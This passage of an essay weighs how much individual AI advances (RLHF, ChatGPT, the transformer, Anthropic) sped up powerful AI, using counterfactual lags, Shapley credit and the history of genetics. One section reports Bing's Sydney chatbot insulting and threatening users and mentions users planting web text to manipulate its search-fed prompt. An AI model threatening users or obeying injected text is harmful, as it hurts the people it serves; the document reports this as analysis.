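He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, and that such totals vary by about 50 per cent depending on markets and how well products do. He attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to products. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8 to 20 per cent of the products' share, which seemed about right to him for the biggest AI product in years. When Reuters reported an estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of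 its impact by half.

Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. Once he saw the $10 billion figure as 2 to 5 per cent of the total, he was "probably happy to agree" with it. He guessed that a rise of that size would bring artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks.

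Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go more directly into general AI than most investment does, making each dollar three to five times as effective. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka added the rest to account for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and for the prospect that the extra money would attract more. He said the two estimates were not "enormously far" apart, and their nearest ends differ by a factor of two.

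This partial agreement depends on an investment total that neither man had measured. Another commenter thought the total was much too high. He calculated that if four big companies each invested $50 billion, each could hire about 55,000 people, when their entire staffs numbered roughly 100,000 to 200,000. He guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together. If the total were $100 billion, ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 10 per cent of it, and Christiano's rule of thumb would give a delay of about a month.

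Habryka and Christiano disagreed more about RLHF itself. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it, which would be at least four to eight weeks by his figures. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues instead, which would make RLHF's share close to zero.

### Sydney as a test of the substitute

Christiano's evidence came from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. In the side-by-side comparisons he had seen, the difference was real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that text-davinci-002 had learned from the model outputs that reviewers rated highest, which one of them argued is itself a kind of reinforcement learning. The comparison may therefore show how little the reward model added, but it is weaker evidence about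 a model trained without any human ratings. OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining data between the two.

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its training for conversation, its ease of use, and the public's failure to notice how much models had improved since GPT-3. He expected people to notice the improvement no later than the release of GPT-4, which came three and a half months after ChatGPT.

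In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, known by its code name, Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. In a comment on *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, Gwern guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF and had instead hurriedly fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 on sample dialogues. Gwern later added that this had proved correct. Habryka concluded that Microsoft had tried the next best method after RLHF and ended up with an "economically unviable" product.

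The comparison between Sydney and ChatGPT was not controlled, however. Sydney had a newer base model and less preparation, and it added live search results to its prompt, which some users tried to exploit by planting text on the web. Another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself much more than text-davinci-002 or LaMDA, neither of which was trained with RLHF, and blamed Microsoft's training. Habryka conceded that poor data could plausibly explain the failures, but he doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would be substantially worse than ChatGPT's. Outsiders would have struggled to settle that bet without knowing how Microsoft had retrained the model.

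Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, wrote that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, without a single complaint of this kind. If so, the substitute, fine-tuning on dialogues, may have been good enough for those users, but not for the much larger crowd that set out to provoke the chatbot. In the discussion with Habryka, Gwern similarly said that average scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a model behaves under attack.

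The function lag for RLHF therefore depends on whether its function is to produce useful answers or to avoid disastrous ones. Sydney is good evidence that a hurried substitute was bad at avoiding disastrous answers, but weak evidence about how a careful substitute would have done. Three months later, LIMA showed that careful demonstrations could work well, though mostly on ordinary requests.

### Whether the effects have to add up

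Christiano had a more general objection to estimates like Habryka's. Many other things affected AI investment, including OpenAI's existence, Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively, and the surprising effectiveness of transformers. He wrote that these sources of variation together have to account for 100 per cent of the variation in investment, "not 100000%".

He later pointed out that this rule is less strict than it sounds, because what adds up is the variance, the square of the typical effect. If the influences are independent, then

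total variance = (effect 1)² + (effect 2)² + …

Suppose 100 independent influences each typically move investment by $10 billion, up or down. Their combined effect typically varies by $100 billion (the square root of 100 × 10²), whereas simply adding them would give $1,000 billion. So 100 different events could each have a $10 billion effect even if total investment typically varies by only $100 billion. Habryka said he had been thinking about the maths "a bit wrong" and would consider how it changed his estimates.

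Credit can also add up to more than 100 per cent when contributions depend on one another. One commenter gave the example of a company with two founders, neither of whom would have started it alone. Each founder's counterfactual impact is then the whole company, so their impacts sum to 200 per cent. Parisi's conjecture is the reverse case, because removing either group would have changed nothing.

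ChatGPT needed both a capable language model and a way to make it follow instructions. The contributions of the transformer and RLHF therefore overlap, and we can't add them to get their combined effect. Christiano's check helps catch extravagant claims about many separate influences, but it can't show that any particular estimate is right.

### Recurrent networks without the transformer

In a 2021 debate about whether AI advances smoothly or in jumps, Gwern argued that if nobody had invented the transformer, OpenAI would have spent about $10 million on a recurrent successor to GPT-2, seen little improvement and stopped. In this scenario, researchers would have kept using recurrent networks of under 100 million parameters, and Google and several Chinese groups would not have built the large models that followed GPT-3. People would have called language modelling a mature technology that needed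 either new ideas or decades more growth in computing. Gwern thought this was evident because no recurrent network had kept the trend going.

Christiano replied that nobody can observe the counterfactual "by simply looking", because it depends on what other researchers would have tried and how well those attempts would have worked. He also asked what exactly Gwern's counterfactual left out. By 2017 many researchers were already using attention with LSTMs, so a world in which attention never caught on is very different from one in which nobody thought of self-attention. Another reader recalled that Gwern had earlier seemed to expect recurrent networks to hold up with minor changes.

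Christiano is right about the method. Few researchers worked on recurrent networks once they had transformers, so we would expect no strong recurrent rival in 2021 whether or not one was possible. Mamba showed in 2023 that recurrent designs could still improve a great deal.

Gwern's prediction of a long wait is easier to defend if it rests on funding. If developers' computing budgets had doubled only every two years, closing the efficiency gaps that Gundlach and colleagues estimated would have taken about 12 to 17 years instead of three to four. Disappointing results from a recurrent GPT-3 might well have scared investors off. But the long wait also requires that nobody publish a transformer in the meantime, and someone probably would have within a year or two.

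### Removing a whole organisation

In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter guessed that competition from Anthropic had led to two significant product features and had shortened, or would shorten, the time to powerful AI by three to five months. He thought this was mainly because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. He was sceptical of the argument that others would have done the same anyway, which he thought assumes too much certainty about their behaviour.

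The post's author replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring powerful AI forward by as many months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research would have continued, and companies already working on large models had enough money to keep going at nearly full speed until GPT-4. The commenter thought that early releases compound by attracting money and talent, so they would bring powerful AI forward by even more than the change in release dates. The author answered that those releases and investments would almost certainly have happened at some point before powerful AI, so moving them all three months earlier should speed up the whole process by at most three months.

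The reply makes a strong case against assuming that the effect must exceed the change in release dates. It is weaker as an argument that the effect must be small, because some investment may depend on how long people have known about a product. The author accepted that investment probably depends partly on the time since the first burst of publicity and partly on what the models can do.

An alternative history posted on the same forum removes much more. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, never talks to Bostrom or to the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and neither company nor Anthropic exists. Transformers still come out of machine translation, but Google, Microsoft and Chinese companies treat language models as ordinary business software. Their models reach roughly GPT-3.5's level of training computation in 2025 and GPT-4's size in 2026, both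 about three years later than in reality.

The delay then shrinks, because chips have kept improving while nobody was training very large models. A model of GPT-4's size costs millions of dollars to train instead of more than $100 million, and by 2028 the imagined world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress. If this is realistic, a delay of three years at one point may matter little a few years later.

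A commenter on the story thought that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them would have been only six months to a year behind ours by 2025. The commenter noted that Kurzweil and others were already predicting human-level machines, and that the Turing test and Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, were famous. In the commenter's view, different companies might have led, with less attention to the risks. The author replied that people too readily assume that technology is predetermined, and cited solar power, which had languished for a couple of decades.

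The two disagree mainly about whether another company would have bet heavily on scaling language models. The author's view has some support, since Google had the transformer first and still left the early scaling to OpenAI. But the author accepts that a story is not evidence, and the commenter's figure is also a guess.

### How far to trust the numbers

| Who made the estimate | What they removed | Effect |
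|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI a few days later |
| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | 1 to 4 weeks later |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's release | 8 to 16 weeks later |
| A commenter in 2023 | Anthropic | 3 to 5 months later |
| A commenter on the alternative history | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any replacement | AI 6 to 12 months behind by 2025 |
| The author of the alternative history | Yudkowsky's influence, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | Large models about 3 years late in 2025–26, mostly caught up by 2028 |

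The estimates are larger when more is removed from history, which shows that the estimators were being sensible but not that they were accurate. The estimates aren't independent, because nearly all of these people belong to one online community and read one another's arguments. Unlike a forecast of next year's investment, these numbers also can't be checked, because the worlds they describe, such as one without ChatGPT, never happened.

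Most of the estimators also had something at stake. Christiano saw hastening powerful AI as a drawback, so he had a reason to believe that his work had done little of it. He also had a reason to believe the opposite, because he thought that doing RLHF early had helped safety research and would want that contribution to have mattered. Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF was helping companies to commercialise AI, so a large effect would show that he had been right. The commenter who blamed Anthropic for three to five months favoured campaigns to slow the laboratories down. Their arguments may still be right, but these stakes are a reason to put more weight on what they knew first-hand, such as which teams were planning what, than on their totals.

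According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman has since said in an interview that "with full hindsight" a few people could probably have built something at GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. That would have been three or four years before ChatGPT. According to the site's summary, the barrier was insight rather than resources.

If Schulman is right, a discovery can go unmade for years after it becomes possible, even in a field full of capable people. But the work looks much easier in hindsight. A team in 2018 would not have known which experiments to skip, and Christiano's own attempt at a language version of RLHF in 2017 had not looked promising enough to scale up. Schulman's estimate therefore suggests how early the work might have been possible, but gives little indication of when others would have done it.

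Events since 2023 don't settle the dispute over ChatGPT. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. If ChatGPT had moved this whole curve forward by four weeks, the top of Christiano's range, revenue on any given date would be about 9 per cent higher at 2024's growth rate. Habryka's 16 weeks would make it about 43 per cent higher. The growth multiple was 47 per cent larger in 2025 than in 2024, so even the larger effect could be indistinguishable from ordinary variation between years.

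The figures suggest that the 2023 guess about Anthropic covered only part of its effect. Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and Anthropic's rising share has raised the combined growth rate. Some of Anthropic's growth came from taking market share from OpenAI, so we can't assume that all of that revenue depended on Anthropic's existence.

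## Whether short lags make originators replaceable

The estimated design lags for the four AI ideas run from a few days to four years, and in more than half of the cases the upper end is a year or less. Someone who thinks originators are replaceable could treat this as good evidence. The full argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Other people were close to the idea when its originator published it.
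2. Without the originator, one of them would have published it soon afterwards.
3. The replacement would have been the same idea in every way that matters.
4. It would have arrived in the same order relative to other ideas.
5. People would have used it in the same way.
6. A short delay does little harm.
7. Therefore the originator made little difference.

A multiple discovery is evidence that other people were close to the idea and, if they worked independently, that one of them would soon have published it. It doesn't show whether their version would have been the same, whether later discoveries would have come in the same order, or whether people would have used the idea in the same way, because it records only who had the idea and when. How much harm the delay would have done depends on what the idea was worth in the meantime.

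### What a second discoverer does not supply

Historians may count two versions of an idea as one discovery even though the versions lead to different things. The Darmstadt and OpenAI summarisers of 2019 used the same logic, but only OpenAI could extend its method directly to any request a user might type. Bikard's comparison of universities and companies suggests that who makes a discovery can also matter.

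AI ideas often arrive close together, so a short delay to one can change their order. The transformer came eight months before ELMo's pretrained LSTMs, so if it had come one to two years late, ELMo would have been first. Researchers would have spent the time in between learning to pretrain recurrent networks, and companies would have decided whether to pay for bigger models based on what those networks could do.

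People also use an idea differently depending on how it is framed. WebGPT and Auto-GPT ran much the same loop, but WebGPT looked like an assistant and Auto-GPT looked like an independent worker.

Short lags support a weaker conclusion than replaceability, that the originator made little difference to when somebody had the idea. That may be enough for a historian arguing that science doesn't depend on a few rare geniuses, but it isn't enough for someone deciding whether to work on an idea or whether to publish it.

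### Having an idea sooner

In the comments on Christiano's account of RLHF, one reader argued that if other people would have developed the method anyway, his work must have had no net effect. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters," and he thought this was the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. By the reader's reasoning, he said, scaling up language models would also have no effect on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, because people would have done it for other purposes.

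The value of a lead is its length multiplied by what the idea is worth per month. If a new drug saves 1,000 lives a month, a team that brings it forward by three months saves 3,000 lives, however many rivals were close behind. When the lag is short, the originators' contribution is small compared with the idea's total value, but it may still be large compared with what they could have achieved on other work.

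The best objection is that a lead is valuable only if people use the idea during that time. Biology gained very little from Mendel's long lead, and few people used step-by-step prompting before Google's paper. Producing a lead also takes researchers away from other work, which is a loss if they could have done something that nobody else was about to do.

Developing an idea sooner is sometimes worse. Christiano counts hastening powerful AI as a harm, and RLHF gave both safety researchers and companies an early start. The reader presented this as a dilemma. If others were about to develop RLHF, the work was pointless, and if they weren't, it sped up AI. Christiano replied that in the second case one would have to compare the harm with the benefit. His position is consistent if a few months of early experience were worth more to safety researchers than to companies. That is plausible for 2020,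 when few companies were selling chatbots built on large language models, but neither man had measured the harm or the benefit.

### Whether an early gain grows

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, is a more ambitious reply. It lists replaceability first among a few dangerous arguments for advancing AI, and uses Christiano's defence of RLHF as its example.

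Part of the essay disputes that others were close to the same ideas. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that looked obvious to one group might not have occurred to the others. The early doubts about RLHF support this.

Conjecture also argues that a small gain early in a period of exponential growth has large effects later. The essay illustrates this with a hypothetical graph of two rising curves, in which the curve that is slightly ahead reaches a line marking the first "lethal" AI much sooner.

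This is easy to check with a simple model. Suppose that capability doubles every year, starting from 1, and that a new idea raises it at once by 10 per cent. The gap between the two curves starts at 0.1 and also doubles every year, so after five years it is 3.2. But the date on which the higher curve reaches a given level moves forward by only

doubling time × log₂(1 + gain)

which here is 0.14 years, or about seven weeks. It is seven weeks whether the level is one year away or twenty. So Conjecture is right that the gap in capability grows, but under steady growth the gap in time does not, and the essay's main worry is a date. The same holds if progress speeds up as it goes, provided that its speed depends only on the level already reached.

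An idea that speeds up growth can have a larger effect. If it cut the doubling time from 12 months to 11, five doublings would take 55 months instead of 60. But if a rival would have had the same idea six months later, the originator would have sped up growth for only those six months. The lasting gain would be about two weeks, so a short lag also limits the gain from faster growth.

The lead in time would keep growing only if the early gain attracted money or talent that would otherwise have come much later or not at all. Habryka believed ChatGPT had this effect.

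Two other effects can shrink a lead. In a passage that Conjecture quotes, Christiano mentions diminishing returns when many people work on something at once. If twenty teams are testing similar ideas, a twenty-first will mostly repeat their results. Followers can also catch up because chips keep improving, as in the alternative history without DeepMind and OpenAI. Conjecture itself describes progress as an s-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, so a group that starts later on the same curve ends up at the same height.

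Christiano also thinks holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, a gap between what models could do and what people had got them to do. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt as people noticed the gap and caught up. Conjecture replies that closing an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities sooner, and that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe in which models.

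Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which it says took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, drastically slowing progress. The interval before Google's paper was 18 months, and nobody has measured how much it slowed progress. The episode also gives some support to Christiano, who expected an overhang to produce jumps like PaLM's large gain from a change of prompt.

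### When everyone says that someone else would have done it

Conjecture's last reply is that if every safety researcher reasoned like Christiano, their small accelerations "would quickly add up". Christiano guessed that his work had brought powerful AI a few days closer. If 100 people each brought it four days closer, and the effects were additive, it would arrive 400 days sooner, or just over 13 months.

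The effects of the 100 people add up only if each person removes a different delay, not if they could replace one another, as the two groups that solved Parisi's conjecture could. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives an example with GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI at first withheld in part. Suppose that ten people can each replicate the model and release it, and that the first release does all the damage. Each person's individual effect is zero because the other nine would have released it anyway, so adding up the individual effects would make the group look harmless.

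A member of the group can argue that if the other nine are going ahead regardless, holding back prevents nothing and may give up some benefit. That is correct if the member's decision has no connection with the others', but less convincing if the ten know one another, could agree on a rule, or are all relying on the same published argument. Someone who publishes a widely read essay calling the work harmless may change many decisions at once, so they should consider the combined effect.

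Conjecture also thinks that people are biased judges of such arguments. Developers gain money, publications and prestige by advancing AI, so they tend to find reasons for doing it, and any one group can go ahead without the consent of the rest. Conjecture therefore calls for an "overwhelming" case before anyone advances AI for the sake of safety. But that standard would also block work whose benefits outweigh its side effects, but not overwhelmingly. As Christiano pointed out in the same discussion, most things have some negative effects.

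### Dividing the credit

The GPT-2 example shows that a person's counterfactual contribution can be zero even when the group's contribution is large. The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way of dividing the total.

Suppose an idea is worth 10 units a month for 24 months, until something better replaces it. Team A discovers it at month 0. Without A, team B would have discovered it at month 6.

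| Who works on the idea | When it arrives | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Never | 0 |
| Only B | Month 6 | 180 |
| Only A | Month 0 | 240 |
| Both | Month 0 | 240 |

A's counterfactual contribution is 240 − 180 = 60, and B's is 240 − 240 = 0. These sum to 60, so 180 of the 240 in value is credited to no one.

A team's Shapley share is the average of what it adds across every possible order of adding the teams one at a time. If A comes first, A adds 240 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, B adds 180 and A adds 60. A's share is the average of 240 and 60, which is 150, and B's is the average of 180 and 0, which is 90. The two shares add up to 240.

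Sempere favours this method because the shares always add up to the total, people in identical positions get identical shares, and nobody gains by strategically arriving early or late. In the GPT-2 case, each of the ten people gets a tenth of the blame.

| B's lag behind A | A's counterfactual contribution | A's Shapley share | B's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 months | 60 | 150 | 90 |
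| 12 months | 120 | 180 | 60 |
| 24 months | 240 | 240 | 0 |

The top row is Sempere's version of the Newton and Leibniz case, where each man's counterfactual contribution to calculus is zero and each gets half the credit. In the bottom row, A had no rival within the useful life of the idea, and the two measures agree.

If A knows that B will carry on, A needs the counterfactual contribution to decide whether to do the work. It is also the right number for estimating how much later the world would have had the idea without A. Shapley shares are useful for dividing a prize or blame among everyone who could have produced the result, so B's share of 90 does not imply that B changed anything.

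But with two teams, each share is what that team would contribute on average if the other had an even chance of failing. If A fails half the time, B adds 180 in those cases and nothing in the rest, or 90 on average. A funder who calls B redundant after A succeeds forgets that nobody knew beforehand that A would succeed. Merton made the same point in defending "wasteful duplication".

Shapley shares depend on who is counted. If a third team would have had the idea at month 9, A's share falls from 150 to 125, although A's counterfactual contribution is still 60. In one of Sempere's own examples, a charity that reminds people to get vaccinated has a share of 250,000 vaccinations if the Indian government is treated as a single body, but about 45,000 if the government is split into ten necessary bodies. This dependence is a serious problem for the history of AI, because we mostly don't know which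 rivals stopped when they read the originator's paper.

Whether the Shapley value is a good guide to action depends on what other people have already decided. Sempere imagines twenty people who can either all join a project worth 100, which needs every one of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Each person's counterfactual contribution to the joint project is 100, so people who maximise counterfactual contribution will all join and produce 100 in total. Each person's Shapley share of the joint project is only 5, so people who maximise Shapley value will work alone and produce 200 in total.

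Critics of the method point to cases where someone else has already committed. Suppose another donor is certain to pay for a project that saves three lives and needs only one donor. You could also pay for that project, or pay for a second one that saves one life. Choosing the first project gives you a larger Shapley share, 1.5 lives rather than one, but saves three people in total instead of four.

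### Whether science had to take the shape it did

These calculations ignore the possibility that B's version would have differed from A's. Historians and philosophers of science have argued about that possibility for decades, often using multiple discovery as evidence.

The presenter Jeremy Clarkson made this argument in a BBC debate about the greatest Briton, where he spoke for the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. He said that nobody else could have built Brunel's bridges, ships and railways, but someone else would have thought of natural selection without Darwin, and Wallace did. Radick (2016), in *Experimenting with the scientific past*, thinks Darwin's defender had no good answer. Agreeing would have made Darwin replaceable, but disagreeing would have made natural selection seem to depend on one man's mind, when people expect scientific truths to be there for anyone to find. Radick adds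 that Darwin's and Wallace's theories were arguably not equivalent, which Clarkson's argument ignores.

The philosopher Ian Hacking used "inevitabilist" for someone who thinks that any successful investigation of the same subject would reach roughly the same results as ours, and "contingentist" for someone who thinks that a different science could have been just as successful. Kinzel reports in *Are the results of science contingent or inevitable?* that Hacking rated himself 2 on a scale from 1, for a strong inevitabilist, to 5, for a strong contingentist. Hacking's typical inevitabilist is the physicist Steven Weinberg, who believed that reality leads physicists towards one final theory wherever they start, although he accepted that a collapse in funding could stop them from reaching it.

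Darwin is a popular test case. In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), the historian Peter Bowler imagined that Darwin never published *On the Origin of Species*. According to Kinzel's summary, Bowler argues that late nineteenth-century biologists would still have believed in evolution, but mostly as progress towards a predetermined goal. Bowler doesn't claim that this biology would have been as successful as ours. If he is right, the function lag for some theory of evolution was close to zero, but the theory would have been substantially different.

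Radick's own example is genetics. In 1900 three botanists reported patterns of inheritance that Mendel had found in peas. In these patterns, each seed is either yellow or green, and yellow is dominant, so a cross between the two types gives yellow seeds. The Cambridge biologist William Bateson made these patterns the foundation of a new science. The Oxford biologist W. F. R. Weldon objected that real peas do not fall into two groups. In 1902 he published a colour plate of seeds from commercial breeders that ran from deep green to deep yellow. He argued that a gene's effect depends on the other genes and on the environment, so even dominance is not fixed. He thought a breeder who chose the right ancestors could produce peas in which green was dominant.

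Weldon died of pneumonia in 1906, aged 46, with a book on inheritance almost finished. Radick argues that if Weldon had lived to publish it, biologists might have treated Mendel's patterns as a special case instead of the starting point for every student. In an abstract for a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Radick applies the philosopher John Beatty's definition, under which history matters when a particular future depends on a past that was not bound to happen.

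Radick (2024), in *Alternative paths for genetics, then and now*, expects that breeders would still have crossed plants in Mendel's way and that the early work on fruit-fly chromosomes would have gone much as it did. He also expects that Watson and Crick would still have found the double helix, because they relied on X-ray images, chemistry and physical models. But he thinks the framing would have changed, and geneticists would have expected every study of inheritance to vary the environment as well as the genes.

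Radick also thinks this would have affected people outside science. Bateson and his allies taught that heredity largely settles a person's fate, and Bateson was pleased when a Scottish soldier called his lecture "Scientific Calvinism". Radick accepts that eugenics would have become an international movement anyway, but he thinks Weldon's ideas, if better known, could have weakened the scientific authority that eugenicists claimed in America in the 1920s and Germany in the 1930s.

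If this is right, whoever supplies the framing of a discovery can have a lasting effect even if someone else would soon have made the same discovery. It makes little difference now whether biologists learned Mendel's patterns in 1900 or 1901, but students still begin with his peas more than a century later.

In a 1902 lecture, Weldon also described experiments on water fleas in which changing either the variety or the surrounding solution changed the length of their spines. In 1909 Richard Woltereck reported similar experiments and introduced the norm-of-reaction curve, a graph of how a trait in one genetic type varies with its environment. The gap was only seven years, but the idea never became the starting point for genetics. Radick thinks it might have if Weldon had been there to promote it.

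Radick tested part of his claim in a classroom. From 2012 he and his colleagues at Leeds taught a genetics course that began with the many causes of heart disease and introduced Mendel's patterns late, as exceptions. By the end the students believed less strongly, on average, that genes determine traits, while the beliefs of students on a standard course hadn't changed. However, the new course gave nine lectures to about thirty humanities students, while the standard one gave more than thirty lectures to about as many biology students, and the results might reflect those differences. Even a perfect trial would show only that a framing affects students, not that biologists would have adopted Weldon's framing if he had lived.

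### The inevitabilist's answer

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber thought the three rediscoveries of Mendel's laws in 1900 proved that their discovery was inevitable. About fifteen years later, he wrote that without the three rediscoverers, the same principles would have appeared within a year through "six rather than three discerning minds". Inevitabilists can also point to the Soviet Union, which rejected Mendelian genetics under Trofim Lysenko, damaged its agriculture and eventually accepted the theory again. They can add that biotechnologists have moved single genes between species with the expected result, as with goats that produce spider silk in their milk.

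Radick says this evidence supports the inevitability of the Mendelian gene much less than it seems to. The rediscoveries show that several people were ready to find the patterns in 1900, but not that later biologists had to build their teaching around them. The Soviet case shows that Lysenko's alternative was bad, but Weldon's was a different one. The goats are stronger evidence that separable genes exist, but Weldon did not deny that organisms inherit something that affects their traits.

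Another inevitabilist reply, which Hacking called "put up or shut up", is to ask for an alternative science that works. Contingentists usually point to theories that scientists abandoned early, like Weldon's. The philosopher Steven French objects that if an abandoned theory was only a sketch, nobody can say whether it would have succeeded, and if scientists had worked it out in detail, they probably dropped it for good reasons. Contingentists answer that building a successful theory takes a whole scientific community, so it is unfair to ask a historian to produce one. Kinzel concludes that no amount of historical evidence is likely to persuade a determined opponent on either side.

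The inevitabilist's best answer is that geneticists eventually arrived at Weldon's main concern without him. Radick himself says that much current research in genetics is about how genes interact with one another and with the environment. But geneticists took most of a century to make that concern central, and by Radick's account people suffered from the delay. The philosopher Léna Soler thinks that such disputes sooner or later come down to whether different paths converge, and how long that takes. Inevitability in the long run is a weak reason to think that an originator's framing made no difference to the people who lived in the meantime.

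Aylward's *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation* argues that nobody has to see the whole of science as either contingent or inevitable. That is a sensible approach to AI, because one can think that some parallel replacement for the recurrent network was bound to appear around 2017 and still doubt that it had to produce text one word at a time, or that an assistant had to come before an agent.

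Framings may lose influence faster in AI than in genetics, because developers get test scores within days and sales figures within months, and a company that has chosen a poor framing can copy a better one. ChatGPT, for example, began as an assistant and now also works as an agent. But Radick attributes part of Bateson's success to the teachable principles and manageable problems he gave new researchers, and software libraries and training recipes do something similar for the transformer.

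### Choosing what to build

A small group can often choose between a crowded idea that everyone can see is important and a neglected one. Suppose the crowded idea is the one in the credit example, worth 10 a month for 24 months, which team A would find at month 0 and team B at month 6. The neglected idea is worth only 4 a month over the same period, or 96 in total. Either team could find it at month 0, and nobody else is looking for it.

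| A works on | B works on | Value of crowded idea | Value of neglected idea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | Crowded | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Neglected | Crowded | 180 | 96 | 276 |
| Crowded | Neglected | 240 | 96 | 336 |
| Neglected | Neglected | 0 | 96 | 96 |

If B has committed itself to the crowded idea, A should take the neglected one. A would add 60 to the crowded idea and 96 to the other, even though its Shapley share of the crowded idea is 150. If neither team has committed yet, it is best for the slower one to move to the neglected idea. The worst outcome is for both teams to leave the crowded idea because each assumes the other will do it. A group should therefore look for signs that its rivals are committed, such as early results or a team hired for the purpose. Structural biologists greatly overestimated how often rivals would scoop them, and an AI group that made the same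 mistake could give up an idea nobody else was close to.

Neglected ideas are also risky, since people may be ignoring them because they are not worth much. Suppose a neglected idea would be worth as much as the crowded one if it worked, and nobody else would find it for 24 months. It would then beat a six-month lead on the crowded idea if it had more than a 25 per cent chance of working. With five independent rivals a year, the expected lead on the crowded idea is only about ten weeks, so a 10 per cent chance would be enough. Ideas whose importance nobody can see in advance would probably wait longest without their originators, but the originators also have to persuade people to use them. A group that chooses such an idea should set aside time to test and explain it, as Wei and colleagues did for step-by-step prompting.

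A group has a good reason to join a crowded race if it would build the idea differently and the difference would last. Suppose that A's version is worth 11 a month because of its better framing, and that B's would have arrived six months later, been worth 10 a month and never caught up. Over 24 months A contributes 84, with 60 from the head start and 24 from the framing. If the idea stays useful for ten years, the head start is still worth 60, but the framing is worth 120. However, rivals may copy the framing after a few months, and then it adds little. A small group also has less influence than a large company over what most users see, although Auto-GPT shows that one developer can sometimes change how people talk about a technology.

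For a harmful idea, the same figures measure harm. A group that releases one six months before a rival would have is responsible for 60 units of harm on the counterfactual measure, and it also deprives others of six months to prepare. If several groups could release the idea, each may find that its own contribution is close to zero, as in Sempere's example of GPT-2. The groups would then do better to agree on a common rule than to calculate separately.
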